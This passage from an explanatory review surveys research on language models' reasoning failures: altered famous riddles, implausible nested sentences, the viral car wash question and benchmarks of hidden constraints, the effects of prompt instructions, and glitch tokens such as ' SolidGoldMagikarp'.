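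Models are more likely to make this kind of error when they have to answer before working through the problem. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 that a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and that the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When they asked for the answer first, GPT-4 gave $1.25 for the pen, then wrote in its explanation that 2.25 minus 2 is 1.25. When they asked for the reasoning first, it correctly gave 25 cents. This is only one reply for each order, but it shows how an early wrong answer can distort the reasoning that follows.

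### How often models miss the change

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K with different numbers and, in some questions, irrelevant information. Both changes lowered the scores of common models. In the same year Nezhurina and colleagues published the "Alice in Wonderland" question, which says how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, but leading models of the time often got it wrong. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these studies.

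The changes in GSM-Symbolic left the questions as hard as before or made them harder, but Malek and colleagues made their puzzles easier. A model that could solve the original puzzle would therefore be expected to solve the changed one. They took 97 well-known puzzles, changed as few words as possible to make each answer trivial, and gave both versions to ten models. Four people marked the answers. The table shows the percentage correct for six of the models.

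| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The drop ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the paper's text gives a smaller range than its table. Newer models and those with a reasoning mode had smaller drops.

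The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the people writing the trivial versions were told to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models answered correctly. The low scores therefore partly reflect how Malek and colleagues chose the questions, and are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on a randomly altered riddle. The comparison between models is more useful, though it may be unfair to whichever models the writers used for checking.

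The content of the replies is better evidence that the original puzzles caused the errors. Graders looked for assumptions or steps that fit the original puzzle but not the new version, and found them in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 replies and in 38 of o1's. In 22 of its replies, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

One puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour, if any two of different colours both turn into the third colour when they meet. The answer is no, but it changes to yes if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon. For this version, o1 correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was invalid. It adapted the original's proof of impossibility and, because the proof no longer ruled out an all-maroon group, concluded that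 one was possible. A score based on final answers would have missed this error.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a different setting and vocabulary but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. On the original versions of these 64 puzzles alone, o3 scored 73%. So the models could follow much of the logic when the wording did not resemble a famous puzzle. The selection again favours this result, because o1 and a Gemini model wrote the new versions, and Malek and colleagues kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

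*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. It reports almost perfect accuracy on the originals. On the altered puzzles, human judges marked 59.7% of o3's answers correct, 58.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 54.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 29.5% of GPT-4o's. Among the five smaller open models, Qwen did best with 49.7% and Mistral worst with 22.1%.

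In one of the altered riddles, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room of armed marksmen, and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. One model still chose the lions, and it justified the old answer with a made-up claim that lions would be dead or extremely weak after three days without food.

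To find where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split replies from the five open models into single steps and checked the premise and conclusion of each. About half the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third reached a wrong conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were relying on too little evidence, assuming something the puzzle did not state, and misreporting what it did state. GPT-4o helped with the sorting and agreed with human judges 71% of the time. These categories describe how a step fails but not whether the model took it from the original puzzle, so they are weaker evidence of recall than the replies Malek and colleagues classified by hand.

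A stricter prompt helped a little. It told the models to read the puzzle twice, work step by step, check the answer against the question, and not use memorized solutions. It also allowed them to say that information was missing. The open models gained 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them still got more than 40% of the altered puzzles wrong.

### Sentences with no famous original

If common continuations are the cause, models should also make such errors with new sentences when one reading is much more plausible than the other. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested this using sentences with clauses nested in the middle. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one such clause. "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two, one inside the other, and the test sentences had up to six.

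Half of the 360 sentences describe likely events. The other half have the same grammatical structure, but their verbs are swapped to describe unlikely events, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Three models answered questions about who did what, with and without a reasoning mode. A model that relied on the grammar alone should do equally well on both kinds of sentence. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the easiest questions correctly, such as "What did the dog do?"

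| Clauses inside the sentence | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the model relied more on plausibility as the grammar became harder to follow. McCoy and colleagues' argument would predict this, because the less certain a model is about how well an answer fits, the more it relies on how likely the answer is in general. Reasoning closed most of the gap for Claude on these questions, but it helped DeepSeek and Gemini more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones.

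Averaged over all question types and all three models, accuracy at six clauses was only a little over 9 percentage points higher for plausible sentences than for implausible ones. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences, but still got only 20.4% right, compared with 14.8% for plausible sentences.

The two sets of sentences differ in wording as well as plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the likely ones, while a program assembled the unlikely ones from a separate list of verbs that includes "echolocated" and "neighed at". Some of the difficulty may come from these unusual words. Using the same words in both sentences and changing only who does what to whom would give a cleaner comparison.

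### Could the change be a typing error?

Someone who receives a near-copy of a famous riddle may reasonably suspect that the sender copied it wrongly. One puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight cases, so the probability of a collision is three quarters. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered three quarters. One reply explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

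Assuming that an odd phrase is a mistake for a more likely one is a sensible way to read a badly worded question, and people do much the same. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding a cipher would likewise turn "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", but did not test this.

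The rewritten puzzles can't show whether a model is recalling an old solution or correcting an apparent slip in the question. In either case, the model should do better when the wording no longer resembles the original. A model that corrects slips should improve because it no longer has a famous version to correct the question towards.

The replies suggest that the models did not take the changes for mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 300 kg limit in its calculation and then contradicted it. In another altered riddle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, which makes five ducks. The model o1 answered three, as in the original, and explained that "the chicken" was a nickname for one of the ducks, whereas a reader who suspected a mistake would have pointed it out.

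The stricter prompt in *PHANTOM RECALL* also told models not to assume a "standard" interpretation unless the puzzle stated it. If the models had mostly been correcting what they took to be typos, this should have removed a large share of the wrong answers, but the gains were modest. The smaller models may have found some of the puzzles too hard. A tester can answer the objection more directly by adding to the prompt that the boat really does carry 300 kg and that the wording is deliberate.

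The research lacks a good comparison with people. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models do significantly worse than humans on the altered puzzles, but their results include no human scores. Malek and colleagues chose edits whose answers should be obvious to anyone, but did not report how many people notice the change. People do carry old methods over to new problems. McCoy and colleagues cite work going back to Luchins in 1942 in which people did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one.

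Madhusudan and colleagues tested only 24 people. Each volunteer read one sentence with one to four inner clauses and answered six questions about it. Plausible sentences were easier at two of these four levels of complexity, implausible sentences were easier at a third, and there was no difference at the simplest level. Three volunteers read each sentence, so each score is based on 18 answers, which is too few to show whether people depend on plausibility less than models do.

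## Why do models overlook an unstated condition, as in the car wash question?

The right answer to the car wash question depends on a fact the prompt doesn't state, which is that the car has to be at the car wash. Such a fact is a hidden constraint. Altered riddles are different because they contain every fact a model needs to solve them. The car wash question started as a joke on social media, and within five months researchers had built two large benchmarks and a preregistered experiment around the same kind of mistake.

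### From a joke to a test of 53 models

On 15 February 2026, according to Jo, a user of the social network Mastodon asked the chat assistants Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

Four days later Wunderlich published a test of 53 models. Without a system prompt, each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning. Only 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right in some runs, and 33 were never right.

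A model can answer "drive" without accounting for the need to get the car to the car wash. Two of the 11 models that passed the first run, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, answered "drive" on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but recommended walking.

People chose "drive" 71.5% of the time, a higher rate than most of the models achieved. Wunderlich counts 48 models below the human score, but the published results give 46, since only the five perfect models and two that were right eight times out of ten scored higher. Ten runs are too few to show that GPT-5, which was right seven times, matches the human average. A model that was right only half the time would still get seven or more right in about one of every six sets of ten runs.

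The human figure is also uncertain because people saw two buttons and had little reason to think for long. Some of the 28.5% who chose "walk" may have tapped without reading the question properly. Still, the result shows that the question is less obvious than the jokes about it suggest.

### Does the wording leave the car's location open?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that such puzzles test whether a model can work out what the user intends, and that a deliberately unclear question will naturally confuse the model.

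The question doesn't say where the car is. But if the car were already at the car wash, its owner would need a second car to drive there, so the choice between walking and driving suggests that the car is at home. Most people seem to read the question that way.

Jo's experiment also counts against the objection. In one condition, the system prompt said that the user was at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs, so the missing location can't be the main cause of the error.

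In the car wash question, the model doesn't need to ask what the user means, because driving is the better advice under any ordinary reading. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, thinks constant clarifying questions would quickly become annoying.

### Moving the car wash farther away

Danilevsky also says that people can no longer reproduce the error at home because models have learned the example. But in Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, 37 of 50 models still chose walking. Opper built its polling service after the February test, so the poll came after that test.

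The result is very different in Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, where 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite explained that 8.5 kilometres is too far to walk comfortably. They gave the right answer, but their reason would apply equally to a trip to a café.

Li and colleagues used this comparison to find out how much the car matters to a model's decision. They took seven models that they could run on their own machines, added the word "Final:" after the question, and calculated how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. Their score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

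$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model assigns "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.4, for instance, "walk" is about 11 times as probable, because $e^{2.4} \approx 11$.

They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. On the coffee trip it makes sense to walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far. On the car wash trip the distance shouldn't matter. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash score should stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected it to form a flat line. If the car were only one consideration among several, the car wash score should fall with distance just as the coffee score does, but from a lower starting point:

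$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is the shift caused by the errand, which should be negative. All seven models showed the second pattern:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Distance at which the car wash score first favours driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
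| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The goal of washing the car made every model more inclined to recommend driving. In six of them, a short distance favored walking more strongly than that goal favored driving, so they recommended driving only when the car wash was far enough away. The two curves had very similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Li and colleagues describe this as the constraint shifting the decision without settling it.

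GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but its shift of −2.5 was almost the same as the −2.4 of Qwen3.5-27B, which failed. Unlike Qwen3.5-27B, it had hardly any preference for walking to begin with, even for a coffee 10 metres away. Other tests also suggest that it hadn't understood the problem any better. It was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, and in 31.7% of its answers to a wider set of questions of the same type.

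A high correlation shows that two curves fall together, but not that the gap between them is constant. For Qwen3-4B, the gap was almost 14 at 10 metres, against an average of about 10. A flat line is also a stricter standard than necessary. A model that accounts for the need to bring the car could reasonably favour driving even more strongly at 10 kilometres, where the distance is a second reason to drive. The six failures are clear enough without the flat line, because their scores were above zero at short distances.

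The models also had to choose immediately, without writing anything first, so the scores describe their first inclination. The two similar scenarios that Li and colleagues used to check the result are less clear than the original. In one, a car needs refuelling, which a person can do on foot with a can. In the other, a car with a flat tyre needs to go to a tyre shop, and Li and colleagues count driving as correct, although their own list of constraint types gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of something impossible.

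A constraint can still determine the answer if the model gives it enough weight. In another test, the cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed, and Li and colleagues varied its price from nothing to $500. At every price, five of six models chose the shop that could do the job. The price affected how strongly they preferred that shop, but never enough to change their answer.

### Which conditions do models miss?

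To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues tested models on their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions. Each question includes a cue that favours a heuristic (a rule of thumb, such as walking when something is near), but an unstated condition makes that heuristic wrong. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on the 142 basic questions, by type of condition.

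| Type of condition | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that time | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |

Models handled most conditions well, with an overall accuracy of 84.2%, but presence conditions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout answered only 29.4% of the presence questions correctly but more than 90% of those about validity and scope. The car wash question is therefore a better example of a specific weakness than of everyday reasoning in general.

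It isn't clear why presence is so difficult. The benchmark combines it only with cues about distance and efficiency, and distance cues were the hardest kind, with an accuracy of 74.0%. Some of the difficulty attributed to presence may therefore come from the short distances.

Weakening the cue raised accuracy in 19 scenarios with three versions each, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In the car wash scenario, the three versions put the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk and two miles away. This fits the results of the distance test, but it doesn't mean that models noticed the condition more often, because a model that overlooked the need to bring the car would also be more likely to recommend driving two miles than 50 metres.

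*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions in 20 categories and found a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode scored highest, at 80.3%. The models' average score was tied for lowest, at 40.0%, in the category that includes a question about returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test them on people.

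BrainBench gives little support to the idea that reasoning mode solves the problem. In the rental car category, reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals imply three. The category has five questions, so each score is based on 15 answers, and the changes are two more correct answers for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude.

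Hay told IBM that the models which fail are usually small or have reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right. More tokens help only if the model uses some of them to consider why the user is making the trip.

### What the other half of a pair reveals

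A high score on these questions may also mean a model has simply learned to prefer the more cautious or laborious option. HOB includes rewritten questions without the hidden constraint, such as the one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, compared with 84.2% on the basic questions. The two sets differ too much in wording for a firm conclusion, so Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs.

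Li and colleagues started with 141 scenarios. Five of 22 trained raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action for each version and two other reviewers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They finalized each batch of texts before showing it to any model. They also preregistered the analysis, recording in advance what they would calculate so that they couldn't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

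The original minimum score for naturalness would have excluded every scenario that passed the other checks, so the researchers lowered it from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale. As a result, some of the questions are rather stilted.

Ten models answered each version seven times. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint demands when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. For the car wash, these are the chances of recommending driving to a customer who wants a clean car and to one who wants a gift card. A good model has a high $p_A$ and a low $p_R$. The difference between them is its selectivity, $S$, which can be converted into a balanced score between 0 and 1:

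$$S = p_A - p_R \qquad\qquad \text{balanced score} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A model that always recommends driving has a $p_A$ of 1 and a $p_R$ of 1. It would answer every trap question correctly, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00, so it never missed a constraint. But its $p_R$ was 0.18, because it often followed a constraint that no longer applied. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. Accuracy on trap questions alone overstates its performance by 0.09. The full results are:

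| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
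| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the trap questions alone but fourth on the pairs. DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. The order of the top four models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap, but the difference between those four and GPT-5.4 is large enough to take seriously.

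Li and colleagues emphasize that nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. For DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the margin of error includes the human figure, so chance may explain the difference. The human figure is also too favourable, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep. The raters' accuracy on trap questions was about 0.03 higher than their balanced score, so some overstatement is normal, but the gap was larger for every model, from 0.04 to 0.11.

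The pairs also separate two kinds of mistake. Models followed a constraint that had been removed at similar rates for all five types of condition. Their failures to notice a constraint that did apply were mainly in the 16 presence scenarios, where the average $p_A$ was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for each of the other types. GPT-5.4 had a $p_A$ of 0.47 for presence and 1.00 for every other type, while Llama 4 Scout had 0.28 for presence. When the user wanted new tyres fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence scenarios, so the weakness is no longer universal.

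Paired questions are easy to grade wrongly, because a hint that helps a judge grade one version can mislead it on the other. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge some of the replies and told it which constraint the scenario was about, even for the versions without that constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no mistakes in 480 judgements.

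### Do models know the condition they overlook?

Wu and colleagues argue that when models overlook a condition, they often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Their evidence comes from SaliTrap, their benchmark of 1,145 questions about tasks that can't work. In one, a worker wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, somebody plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The model should point out the problem instead of doing the calculation.

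Each question contains six numbers on average, which can prompt a model to calculate. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%.

These percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions adversarially, keeping only those that a model had failed. If a model answered a question correctly, they had the question rewritten to hide the trap better. The four models they used for this selection (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also among the twelve they tested, which makes the comparison between models less fair. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had the two highest scores.

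Questions with more numbers were harder for every kind of impossibility. Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbers distract the models. That is plausible, but questions with more numbers may also be longer or better disguised, so adding numbers to the same question would be a better test.

In many replies, a model mentioned the problem and then did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases in which it noticed the trap, but that figure leaves out the cases in which it noticed the trap and refused. GLM-5.1 refused on 27.1% of all questions and went along despite noticing the problem on 44.0%, so the true share is at most 62%, which is still large.

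Wu and colleagues asked four models again about the questions behind these replies. A hint that the task might be impossible was enough to get a correct answer from GLM-5.1 in 98.8% of cases, but from Claude Opus 4.6 in only 60.1%. When the researchers removed the task and asked only about the fact behind it, for example whether an open funnel can hold loose sand, all four models answered correctly in more than 90% of cases.

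This is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had already mentioned the problem in their first replies, so there was little doubt they knew about it. For ten of the twelve models, the more common failure was to do the calculation without objecting, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask about those cases again. They also included no true statements, so a model that called everything impossible would have passed.

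In Jo's first study, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model had been wrong in all 40 runs with no system prompt or only an assigned role, and it corrected itself in 39 of them after this question. Only about one in ten wrong answers across the study had mentioned that the car needed to be there, so the model evidently had knowledge that it usually left out. Jo admits that the follow-up question gives a strong hint. A neutral "Are you sure?" would have been more convincing.

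### Can a better prompt fix the problem?

If models have the knowledge, an instruction might be enough to make them use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs when given the four-part instruction in Jo's first study (situation, task, action, result). Jo attributes this to the task step. The model described the task in terms of the car in all 17 correct replies, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, driving is the natural continuation.

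This would also explain why the instruction failed inside a longer system prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* used the prompt of an interview coaching app, which included a competing instruction to "lead with specifics". In one trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" before working through the four parts. While working through them, it identified that the car had to be there, and it ended by recommending driving. The study didn't test the long prompt without the competing instruction, so the prompt's length may also have contributed.

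Both studies used only one question, and the right answer was always "drive". An instruction that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well. The replies suggest this is less likely to be what happened, because all 100 given with the four-part instruction alone mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. But neither study tested whether the model would recommend walking there for an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card.

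Wu and colleagues tried three instructions on all of SaliTrap. The table shows how often two models avoided the trap.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| First check whether the tools and conditions allow the task | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Judge in one sentence whether the task is possible, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning that the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

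These are large gains over many questions, but every task in SaliTrap is impossible. A model that became suspicious of reasonable requests would score no worse on this benchmark and might score better. The gains are also less complete than they look, because GLM-5.1 with the first instruction avoided the trap in only 57.4% of the questions, even though it almost never did the calculation without objecting. In nearly all the others, it must have noticed the problem late, gone ahead despite it, or refused without giving a good reason.

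CORE-100 can detect such side effects because half of its questions have no trap. Li and colleagues gave four models three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal down into steps and resources. Some of the twelve preregistered comparisons were likely to look like improvements by chance, so they applied a correction that demands stronger evidence. Half of the estimates were negative, and only one improvement met that standard, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal.

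Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy on trap questions, but made it follow absent constraints about 5 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, not part of the twelve comparisons, told the models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 followed absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on trap questions hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would not have revealed this harm.

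These results seem to contradict Jo's, but the answer format may be partly responsible. CORE-100 asks for the choice (A or B) on the first line of the reply. A model that follows this rule gives its answer before it writes out any steps, the order that failed in the interview app. DeepSeek R1 reasons before its reply begins, which may be why it was the only model that clearly improved. However, GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and the same instruction appeared to make it slightly worse.

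The instructions didn't help GPT-5.4 much even with questions like the car wash. All of its missed constraints were in the 16 presence scenarios, and each instruction raised its overall $p_A$ by only 0.004. Within those scenarios, that is an increase from about 0.47 to 0.50.

On HOB, however, listing the conditions helped GPT-5.4 with both kinds of question, so added caution alone doesn't explain the effect. Li and colleagues can't say why their two benchmarks gave different results, since the questions, answer formats and scoring all differ. The next table compares the main results before and after each instruction. For HOB, a question counts as correct only if the model was right in all ten runs.

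| Instruction | Test | With a trap | Without a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation, task, action, result | Car wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 85% | No test |
| Check whether the task is possible | SaliTrap, GLM-5.1 | 25.9% → 57.4% | No test |
| List the conditions | HOB, GPT-5.4 | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| List the conditions | HOB, Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
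| List the conditions | CORE-100, GPT-5.4 | 91.6% → 92.0% | 69.4% → 64.5% |
| Break down the goal | CORE-100, DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% → 99.7% | 87.9% → 88.8% |

Llama 4 Scout shows how an overall score can mislead. Its total on HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but all of the gain came from questions without a trap. The model became worse at the questions that the instruction was supposed to help with.

The two largest improvements in the table are the two that nobody checked on questions without a trap. Jo's instruction could be checked in a few minutes by asking the same model, with the same system prompt, whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

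## What happens when a prompt contains something rare, meaningless or nonexistent?

The car wash question leaves out the fact that decides its answer. Other short prompts cause trouble because of something they contain, such as a string that rarely appeared in the model's training data, an object that doesn't exist, or a question that makes no sense. Even an ordinary word can cause trouble if the model treats it as an instruction.

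### Strings the model barely learned

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and the two steps may use different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If that string is very rare in the model's training text, the model never learns to use the token. Such tokens are called glitch tokens, and models respond to them erratically.

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* how they found it by accident while grouping the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. When they looked for the token closest to the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept turning up, and many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

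When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

Rumbelow and Watkins then had GPT-3 repeat every token in the vocabulary and used a program to discard those it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They had ChatGPT repeat these in lists of 50, which reduced the set to 374 tokens. They classed about 133 as truly weird and 241 as "merely confused". The latter were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". It looks more like ChatGPT was correcting an apparent typo than failing to process the token.

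In the comments under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were among its most active users. The readers suggested that these names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's text to get their own tokens, and that OpenAI later filtered out the comments because they contained little but numbers.

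The filtering is a guess, and it may have been incomplete. If ChatGPT had never seen " TheNitromeFan" in training, it would have had no reason to answer with a number when asked to repeat the name. The answer "182" is easier to explain if a few comments survived in which the name was surrounded by numbers.

A rare token is hard for a model both to read and to write. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, so the embedding of a rare token carries almost no information about the string. Training also lowers the score of every token that doesn't come next, so the model learns almost never to produce a token that never comes next. To repeat a glitch token, the model has to both read it and write it.

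This one-sided push also leaves a trace in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used such traces to search for glitch tokens automatically. Many vocabularies contain some entries that could not have occurred in training, for instance reserved ones. The output vectors of these entries, which the model uses to score them as possible next tokens, end up pointing in similar directions. A token whose vector points the same way is suspect. One of their measures is the cosine distance:

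$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot \bar{w}}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{w} \rVert}$$

Here $w_i$ is the output vector of token $i$, and $\bar{w}$ is the average output vector of the entries known to be unused. The smaller $d_i$ is, the more token $i$ resembles a token that never appeared in training. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and counted those it almost never reproduced. These were typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. The search requires access to the weights, so outsiders can check closed models such as GPT-4 only by prompting them.

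Recent models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, although they tested ten other models. They count 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86% of its vocabulary, compared with 17.17% in the older Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they label it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. A common token can therefore qualify because the model is bad at counting characters, so these percentages don't mean that the problem has grown since 2024. The share of tokens that a model can't repeat may be much smaller.

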